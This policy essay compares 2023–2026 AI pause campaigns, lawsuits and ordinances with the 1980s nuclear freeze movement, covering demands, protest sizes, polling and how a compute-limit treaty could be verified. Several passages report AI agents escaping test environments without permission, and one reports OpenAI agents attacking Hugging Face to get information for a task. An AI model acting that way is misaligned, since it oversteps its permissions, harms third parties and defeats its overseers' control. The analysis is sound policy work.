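A movement can fail to win its demand and still change policy, because officials who reject it often need to offer something else. Reagan offered START and the zero option, and both later became treaties. But officials also choose the terms of what they offer. The freeze would have stopped the next generation of weapons, while START allowed each side to keep improving its weapons within lower limits.

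The movement also had no influence over the agreements once it had shrunk. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after Russia violated it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Meyer writes that antinuclear movements' efforts "worked, sometimes, somewhat, for a while". That seems fair for the treaties, but the United States has not conducted a nuclear test in 34 years.

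## What do AI pause campaigns ask for, and how large are they?

Since 2023, groups campaigning for an AI pause have asked companies, governments and a court to stop different things for different lengths of time. They share a fear that developers will soon build AI systems nobody can control, but they have no equivalent of the Freeze Campaign, which had a single text and a national office.

### From a six-month letter to a treaty

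The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the first widely noticed call for an AI pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be verifiable but did not say who would verify it. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused.

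Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). It took its main idea from the letter and wants a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* puts it. PauseAI proposes that governments impose the pause by treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large training runs would need the new agency's approval. The pause would have no set end date and would last until developers knew how to build such systems safely.

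In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, also organised by the Future of Life Institute. They included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. This prohibition would stop less than PauseAI's treaty, because companies could keep training better models until one came close to the forbidden level. The signatories did not say who would decide where that level was.

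Stop the AI Race, a protest group founded by Michaël Trazzi, wants the United States and China to ban superintelligence by treaty. On 14 November 2026 its supporters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, a few days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. One protester, a former software engineer, argued that only a treaty would work, because if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if the United States alone slowed down, China would. According to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group whose leaders wrote a best-seller on the danger of superintelligence, had proposed a draft agreement in May, modeled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

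The proposal closest to Forsberg's came from outside these groups. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. It would last until both governments could ensure that AI would not escape human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Like the Call, Rice's plan would immediately stop work on both sides, whereas a ban on superintelligence would take effect only when a developer came close to building it.

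### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other non-profits sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI company in a California state court in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Athrappully (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are violating state policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers.

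The plaintiffs' main example is from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

An injunction would bind the companies without a new law or treaty, and a judge would enforce it until a court lifted it. But it would cover only five companies, all American. By the standards of 1980 that is a unilateral halt, a demand Forsberg had persuaded peace groups to abandon.

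The injunction would also keep the five companies in their current order, since none could go beyond its own best model. Smaller developers had already raised this objection to a general slowdown. David Bellamy, a researcher at an Emirati-backed institute that makes open-source AI tools, told NPR that whoever had the strongest model would "dominate the market share". He estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This injunction would let Bellamy's institute keep working and possibly catch up, but a court order with that result would do little for safety. In September, four customers had sued four AI companies for the opposite reason, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

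### The campaign that cites the nuclear freeze

Rothman (2026) wrote in the conservative National Review on 1 December 2026 that the most uncompromising opponents of AI had chosen the freeze as their historical model. He was responding to a Semafor report from the day before on an anti-AI group's new campaign. In the post, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he also repeated the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

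The group is probably Irreplaceable, judging by its slogan, "Freeze AI Now", and its aims. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and people from national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026. It demands "a say" for ordinary Americans in how and where companies use AI, "a stake" in the resulting economy, and "a slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for recruiting supporters in 2026, forming a coalition with unions, parents and faith leaders in 2027, and pressing every candidate for an answer in the 2028 elections. In 2029 the group would push a new president and Congress to pass federal legislation, with binding rules in place by 1 January 2030.

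This is close to Forsberg and Sommaripa's plan of 1980, which also ended with an election. Irreplaceable has at least planned for the year after the election, which the freeze's founders had not. But its timetable fits badly with the word "now". One marcher in London this autumn thought superintelligence might arrive within one or two years, and if he is right, the rules will come too late.

The table compares the demands with the nuclear freeze.

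| Proposal | One demand or several | Who would stop | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | One | The United States and the Soviet Union together | The agreement would have been; the ballots and the House resolution were not |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | One | All AI laboratories | No, unless governments stepped in |
| PauseAI | One | Every country in the treaty | Yes, if governments agree |
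| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | One | Anyone developing superintelligence | Yes, if governments prohibit it |
| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | One | The United States and China together | Yes, if both sign |
| Public Citizen lawsuit, 2026 | One | Five American companies | Yes, if the court grants it |
| Irreplaceable, 2026 | Three | Companies subject to American law | Yes, if Congress legislates |

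The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November would meet none of these demands. The company postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Most of the pause groups follow Forsberg's advice to make one demand, but Irreplaceable makes three. Its demands bring together people worried about jobs, children, electricity bills and extinction, any of whom could support one demand and dislike another. Harold Willens narrowed California's freeze measure to avoid that problem, though New Jersey's result suggests that a broader demand may lose less support than he thought.

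### Hundreds of marchers, not thousands

Protests for an AI pause are still small. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. The organisers' account, *One year of PauseAI UK*, calls it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group then concerned with AI's existing harms, so some of the 300 may not have come to call for a pause.

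PauseAI UK marched again in November, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* puts the turnout in the hundreds. Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar* reports that several hundred people have also gathered in central Stockholm, and that the organisers included Jonas von Essen, a memory champion.

The American protests have been smaller. About 150 people attended the Stop the AI Race rally in San Francisco on 14 November. The group had also announced companion events in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. On 20 October Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, some with signs about data centres and water. If every event was that size, about 1,200 people took part nationwide. Student events may have drawn more, but even several times that number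 would be a tiny fraction of the 750,000 who marched in New York in June 1982.

That is a harsh comparison, because the freeze had been growing for more than two years before the New York rally. Forsberg presented her idea in December 1979 to about 600 activists, more than have attended most of these AI protests.

Recruitment is growing quickly. PauseAI is now a confederation of groups in 17 countries. According to a newspaper report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. They reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The group Pull the Plug, which launched in January, has about 300 members. Signing up is easy, and the figures do not show how many of the 681 were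 still active a month later.

Funding is harder to compare. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began a campaign that could spend up to $8 million in five states and beyond (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Freeze Voter raised nearly $3.5 million by November 1984, roughly $11 million in today's prices. The sums are similar, but the institute's campaign is for regulation, not a pause, and one organisation is paying for it, while Freeze Voter raised much of its money through affiliates in 32 states. An anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs Pull the Plug, and people in the technology industry fund several other campaigns.

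### Who belongs to the coalition?

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Through them, the campaign can reach far more people than the pause groups can alone. But most of the partners I can identify are progressive groups, and none is a church. The freeze relied heavily on churches and won in places that had voted for Reagan. The superintelligence statement, which Bannon signed, has support further to the right than the walkout did, although a signature is a much smaller commitment.

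The groups also disagree about tactics. PauseAI's leaders refused to let two members organise illegal protests, and PauseAI says this is why the two founded Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, a British group founded in 2023, lobbies politicians instead of holding demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

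These groups are vulnerable to the actions of people they do not control. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Pause organisers may have to spend as much time answering a charge of violence as freeze organisers spent answering a charge of Soviet influence.

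### Support for a pause, and how much people care

In a national survey that the Future of Life Institute published with the superintelligence statement in October 2025, 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That is not far below the 72% who favoured a nuclear freeze. But the institute was campaigning for the position it asked about. The 64% also includes both people who would never allow superintelligence and people who would accept it after enough testing, so it measures support for putting a condition on development more than support for a halt today.

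Support for the nuclear freeze collapsed when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage. The equivalent for an AI pause is a question that mentions a Chinese lead. Trump is already using China to argue against fears about AI, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". A poll that asks about a pause without mentioning China probably overstates how much support would survive a campaign against the pause.

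Evidence on how much the public prioritizes existential risk is less encouraging for the campaigns. In April, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns. Seismic had no reason to want that result, which makes it more credible. But the research predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and PauseAI's sign-ups suggest that some people have become more worried since then.

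The strongest sign that AI matters to voters is their opposition to data centres. In CBS exit polls at the November 2026 midterms, 76% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers could be focus of Massachusetts ballot question in 2028*. But someone can oppose a local data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without wanting AI research to stop.

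Seismic's ranking and the exit-poll question are not equivalent to Gallup's question about the country's "most important problem", so their results cannot be compared with the 24% who named nuclear war in December 1983. They do suggest a similar gap, in that many people agree with the campaigners about advanced AI but worry more about something closer to home.

### One council votes on superintelligence

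On 3 November 2026, voters in at least 44 municipalities had data-centre measures on their ballots, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Voters opposed construction in 40 of 41 measures, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Don’t Kill the AI Goose That Lays a Golden Egg* (2026). The columnist thinks these votes are a mistake, so he had no motive to exaggerate the opposition.

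The next day the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 for an ordinance banning the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within the city. During the summer it had passed a resolution against research on artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities. Bloomington may be the first city to pass such an ordinance, according to *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) from IPM, the local public broadcaster.

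Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, admitted that the city could not yet enforce it because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence. He hoped that "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" would pass similar bans and force legislators at higher levels to act. Randy Kehler had the same hope for the freeze campaign in western Massachusetts. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance pointless and compared it to a ban on drugs that are "too strong".

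Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed Bloomington's superintelligence ban on 19 November. She asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had. IPM's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) quotes her calling the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling". She also feared that the ban would discourage investment. The council could override the veto with six of its nine votes at its 2 December meeting, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). Rollo said he still hoped to agree on a version that she would sign.

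Most of Thomson's objections would not have applied to the freeze ballot measures, which only asked an official to send a letter, so nobody had to define a violation. Rollo chose to pursue a law and had to defend its enforcement before any other cities supported him. The council also decided the matter without a petition drive, and the freeze had found many of its volunteers through such drives.

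### Early 1981, with the publicity of 1982

In its local organisation, the AI pause movement resembles the freeze around the start of 1981, with a few small groups, turnouts in the hundreds and a plan for reaching larger organisations. It is further behind in votes. By March 1981 the freeze had won in three state senate districts and sixteen towns, while the pause campaigns have one ordinance, which was vetoed.

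AI pause campaigns get much more national attention than the freeze did through 1981. Reporters ignored the freeze in those years, but they have covered AI protests even when only two dozen people came. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill next year to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, and Rice supported the campaigns before they had a large following. One reason is that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, while the campaigns began recruiting the public only recently.

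The freeze movement had local groups in place when public fear peaked. PauseAI, which gained hundreds of volunteers in one week of September 2026, will need them too. Irreplaceable hopes to find its base among people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs. Those people have shown that they will turn out to vote, while the pause groups' supporters have had little chance to show this yet.

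Voters in 2026 have so far rejected local data centers but have rarely been asked about a pause in AI development. In 1982, by contrast, the nuclear freeze was popular with voters, but Colorado would not back converting its own nuclear weapons plant to other uses.

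## How far is an AI pause comparable to a nuclear freeze?

Campaigners who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly want to know whether a movement like the freeze could win support for a pause, while scholars more often ask whether governments could control AI as they control nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Campaigners need an answer to both questions, because they could copy the freeze's methods perfectly and still demand a pause that no government can enforce.

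### Lovely's case for the comparison

The journalist Garrison Lovely presents the freeze as a model for AI campaigns in an article for *The Nation* adapted from his book *Obsolete*. He thinks it proved that a simple demand of both sides, with enough public support, can move the most powerful governments. Randy Kehler said the freeze campaign had broken the hold of a "nuclear priesthood" of experts. Lovely sees a similar priesthood in AI, whose members prefer detailed policy proposals and private influence to mass campaigning. He argues that people can object to what AI companies are building without understanding the mathematics.

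He also cites the Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed far more than Forsberg had asked for, and tells readers not to dismiss an AI treaty as a "pipe dream". He concedes that the freeze had advantages, including a danger nobody could deny.

The 1982 ballots support Lovely's point about experts, since millions of people with no training in nuclear strategy voted on the freeze. Reykjavik is weaker evidence. The summit shows how quickly a treaty that looks impossible can become possible, but Gorbachev had more to do with that than the freeze movement did.

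### Three arguments against it

In National Review, Rothman endorses Charles Krauthammer's old verdict that the freeze had no strategic content. The criticism applies to some extent to an AI pause, because stopping work is not enough to learn how to control AI. PauseAI would keep its pause in place until developers had learned how to do that, but nobody can say how long it would take or who would decide that they had succeeded.

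Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a more practical case, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Five countries had recognised arsenals when the treaty was ratified, and four more have since built the bomb. The Free Beacon credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. It also argues that the pause campaigners are too late, because Chinese hackers have already attacked Taiwanese government websites with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and no sensible leader would give up advanced security tools while under attack.

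The NPT is a poor test of a freeze, though, because it was meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, while Forsberg wanted two countries that already had it to stop building more. A pause would also leave existing security tools in use, just as a freeze would have left existing warheads in place. The point about open-weight models is harder to answer, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government can dismantle a warhead.

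An essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, translated into Russian in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, questions how well nuclear control ever worked. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb and did. The essay also notes that the superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962. It treats nuclear history as a useful starting point for governing AI but not a template, because AI is harder to track, private companies build it, and almost every industry can use it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

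This is the most serious of the three objections to an AI treaty. It is a weaker objection to a campaign for such a treaty, since the essay also argues that politicians need public support before they can impose lasting controls.

### Who would have to stop

In the 1980s, governments ordered, paid for and owned every nuclear weapon, and Congress could have stopped the MX missile by refusing to fund it. The most advanced AI is built by private companies, whose investors and customers would lose something if the work stopped. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It had raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). About thirty people protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and one of them urged colleagues not to buy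 the shares. Missile manufacturers had shareholders too, but their main customer was the federal government, and Congress controlled its budget.

Private ownership also makes a pause harder to win through elections. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, points out that voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach one, whereas the heads of AI companies answer to investors. Freeze Voter could at least try to defeat Reagan. But AI campaigners can fairly complain that nobody elected the people who decide whether to release a dangerous model. They can also ask a court to stop a company, as Public Citizen has done, while no judge was likely to halt a president's missile programme.

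Carter and Reagan controlled the weapons they were negotiating about, but an American president would need the legal power to stop American companies before offering China a halt in AI development. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. If they are right, the demand for a joint halt, which served the freeze movement so well, leaves out the hardest part of an AI pause.

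A short AI pause might need only a handful of signatories, but it would need nearly everyone if it lasted. Forsberg could start with the United States and the Soviet Union because they owned nearly all the world's warheads. A pause on the largest AI projects would also involve few developers at first, mostly in the United States and China. But chips and training methods improve, so each year more companies could do what only the leaders can do now. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts this with nuclear technology, where reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed and intelligence agencies watch a small number of states. Users can also cheaply remove the safety restrictions from openly released models.

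### Whether anyone has seen the harm

By 1980 people had known for 35 years what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Nobody had to be an expert to believe the freeze campaign's physicians, because everyone had heard of Hiroshima.

AI has produced no comparable disaster. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that models had left their test environments and accessed the internet without permission. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, then attacked Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. The Foreign Affairs essay in Minval Politika argues that these incidents are too remote from daily life and have done too little damage to keep politicians under pressure for long.

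That makes a pause harder to win, though Hiroshima alone did not keep Americans worried about nuclear war either. Few ranked it as their top concern until the events of late 1983.

An AI disaster might also be hard to recognise. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger to nuclear winter, the climate cooling that scientists expect from the smoke of burning cities, rather than to the immediate blast. If AI does its damage gradually and indirectly, campaigners waiting for an event like Hiroshima may never see one. The essay also warns that treating AI as a sudden apocalypse encourages all-or-nothing thinking, which made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

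### What inspectors could check

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings about AI with the test-ban talks of 1963, which failed over the number of inspections. An AI pause would raise the same problem, because each government would have to convince the other that something was not happening. Nuclear inspectors could look for particular materials. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, and the closest thing is computing power.

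The United States could check a freeze on Soviet missile silos by satellite, without sending anyone into the Soviet Union. Building a silo meant digging a deep shaft, lining it with concrete and bringing in heavy equipment, which took many months in the open. Satellites could photograph the area repeatedly, and analysts could compare the pictures. Since a freeze allowed no additional silos, one new shaft would be a violation. Other satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch, so a new missile was hard to test in secret. The 1980s dispute over verification was about what satellites could not see, such as the number of warheads inside a missile.

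Now suppose a treaty bans any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁷ calculations. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data. A data centre with 250,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieves in practice), would do 10²⁰ a second and reach the limit after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the site would need about 350 megawatts, as much as a small city.

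Satellite images could reveal a site that size from its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, because the same chips do both. The table shows the evidence inspectors would need in each case.

| What inspectors must establish | Missile silos | AI training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the equipment is | Satellite photographs | Satellite photographs and electricity records for large sites; chip makers' sales records for the rest |
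| Whether there is more of it | New excavation | New buildings, and deliveries of chips to existing ones |
| Whether anyone is breaking the rule | Any additional silo | Logs of what the chips did, and traffic between them, since a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly |
| Whether the records are honest | More photographs, and launches detected from space | Saved copies of the model, and a repeat of part of the training to see if the results match |

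The last two rows require people or monitoring devices inside the data centre, close to a company's most valuable secrets. The Soviet government treated inspectors as spies, and companies and governments would have similar fears about an AI inspectorate.

A cheater could also use a smaller site. A data centre with 25,000 chips using 35 megawatts would look like many others, but the forbidden run would take more than three years. This delay is the main protection a limit on computing power offers, and better training methods would shorten it. If researchers cut the calculations needed for the same ability to a tenth, the small site could produce the forbidden model in 116 days without crossing the treaty's limit. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would have little chance of seeing the research that made this necessary. The nearest Cold War parallel was the mobile missile,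 which was harder to count than one in a silo, but new software did not improve a missile's range and payload tenfold.

An AI pause also lacks the advantage that Forsberg claimed for a complete halt over a ceiling, unless companies switch off every advanced chip, which almost no campaigner wants. The nearest equivalent to a complete halt is a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that, according to the Free Beacon, would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. Satellites can detect a data centre under construction much as they can detect a new silo. But the ban would apply only in the United States, and it would cover useful computing as well as dangerous training.

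### Who would be ahead, and what everyone would give up

Governments that believe they are behind tend to reject a freeze, as the Soviet government did in 1964 and Reagan did in 1982. President Trump believes the United States leads China in AI, and a freeze would lock in that lead, so it should suit him better than it suited Reagan.

He still opposes slowing down. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth reports him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Kluth argues that the country in the lead sees no reason to slow down, and the country behind cannot ease off without losing. Kluth first compares the two countries to players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both would do better by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks the superpowers did so through deterrence. He then suggests that AI is closer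 to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and may crash because neither swerves in time.

The nuclear balance was more favourable to a freeze than AI competition is to a pause because, as Forsberg argued, neither country could use a modest lead to disarm the other. Nobody has shown that a lead in AI would matter as little, and many officials believe it could be decisive. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States and China invest so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a country's power. The belief that a lead could be decisive is probably the biggest obstacle to a joint pause, and it would remain even if inspectors could monitor every chip.

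Campaigners could still cite the American lead in AI to win support at home. Reagan could say that a nuclear freeze favoured Moscow, but an AI pause agreed now would favour the United States, at least on paper. The same argument would make it harder to persuade Beijing to agree.

People would also give up more under an AI pause than under a nuclear freeze. A freeze would not have delayed tools that voters used at work, and it was expected to save public money. An AI pause would save private money that investors want to spend, and patients, companies and researchers might wait longer for better tools. Existing models would remain available, so the loss would be in future benefits, which nobody can measure. Some people, such as workers who expect AI to replace them, would welcome the delay and might benefit from it directly. Few Americans would have benefited directly from a freeze, and missile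 workers would have lost their jobs.

### How fast the target moves

The MX missile predated the freeze movement and was still in testing in January 1984, so organisers could still use a 1981 leaflet against it two years later.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, and companies had far exceeded it by the time PauseAI could draw a few hundred people to a march. A limit tied to today's best model will be out of date before a campaign as long as the freeze movement can reach a vote in Congress. A ban on superintelligence does not become outdated in the same way, but opponents can always say that nobody is close to building it.

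The speed of AI development hurts AI pause campaigns more than it helps them, because treaties and elections run on fixed timetables. But it also forces politicians to react more often. According to the Free Beacon, Trump moved in a single summer from a hands-off policy to limiting the release of some models because of their hacking ability.

### Insiders who share the fear

Retired officials endorsed the nuclear freeze, but the people building the missiles did not warn the public about them. With AI, some of the strongest warnings come from the people developing it. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to Formosa Deportiva. Thousands of AI company employees have signed a letter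 asking Washington to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

These statements give campaigners a credibility that Forsberg would have envied. Opponents cannot easily dismiss the fear as ignorance when the engineers share it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* similarly argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have influence over what they build and a responsibility to use that influence.

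The disadvantage is that insiders make the cause look self-serving. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, calls the industry's talk of slowing down a bid for a cartel, in which small competitors could not afford to comply with the rules. It reports that Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation. Pause campaigners have to deny that they are working for Anthropic, much as freeze organisers had to deny thinly supported claims that they were working for Moscow, but several pause groups do take money from people in the industry.

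The employees and executives who share the campaigners' fear have also not made the same demand. The employees asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, and the executives have pledged much less than a halt.

### Which lessons about attention carry over

Several lessons of the freeze have little to do with nuclear weapons. The clearest is that frightening events bring in new people, and existing groups can put them to work. Freeze groups were ready to do this in 1982, and PauseAI similarly organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. Support for a freeze or a pause is also weak evidence that people consider it a priority.

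A simple demand probably matters as much now as it did in 1980, but some AI campaigners have forgotten this. Protesters outside Anthropic's offices in November carried signs that read "Ban RSI", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade themselves without human help. Few shoppers at a Massachusetts supermarket would have signed a freeze petition they could not understand without an explanation.

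*The Day After* is harder to imitate. ABC could frighten its viewers because they already knew what the bomb did. A film about an AI catastrophe cannot rely on a shared memory of a real one, and audiences have decades of science fiction to compare it with.

AI campaigners also face listeners who have heard such warnings before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters that were predicted to end civilisation but have not. The article accepts that each prediction deserves its own assessment, and the absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the danger was imaginary. The near misses over Cuba suggest that luck played a part. But voters who remember the nuclear scare may need more persuading now than voters did in 1982.

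Fear of nuclear war faded even though thousands of warheads remained. The Orlando Sentinel opinion piece *Out Of Control* (2026) complains that one blog post by an AI executive can make the front page while almost nobody notices the United States, Russia and China modernising their nuclear forces. AI now attracts attention because it is new, as the freeze did in 1982 but no longer did by 1984. Frequent new models may renew that interest for longer than a petition could, or people may get used to them.

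## Are AI pause demands being absorbed as the freeze was?

American politicians absorbed the freeze in four ways between 1982 and 1984. Senators Jackson and Warner used the word "freeze" for a plan that would have let both countries keep building nuclear weapons for years. Reagan offered arms talks instead. The House passed a resolution that did not stop any weapons, and the Democrats made the freeze part of their 1984 presidential campaign, which they lost badly. In 2026 AI executives have adopted some of the pause campaigners' language, and the White House has offered a voluntary agreement in place of regulation. Congress has not held even a symbolic vote on a pause, and neither party has clearly taken up the demand.

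### "Pacing" in place of "pause"

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies work out a joint way to "slow or temporarily pause" development if the risks grew (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of those companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supported the request, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it did not call for changing the pace now.

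Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, but that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access.

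Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Amodei has been more open about the difference than Jackson and Warner, who called their plan a freeze. He does not call his a pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay.

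Reporters and readers can miss that distinction. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models", but the company had postponed one training run by at least six weeks. Because Common Dreams is sympathetic to the campaigners, a mistake like this could persuade their supporters that the work is done.

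In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy to stop development when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month. Yet Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

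Critics on opposite sides suspect that Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused its co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. The safety commentator Liron Shapira complained instead that a company that warns about AI while building it makes building it look acceptable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported both charges and thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. They may well be, but their language could still weaken the pause campaigns. Reagan seems to have sincerely hated nuclear weapons, which probably made his alternative to a freeze easier to believe.

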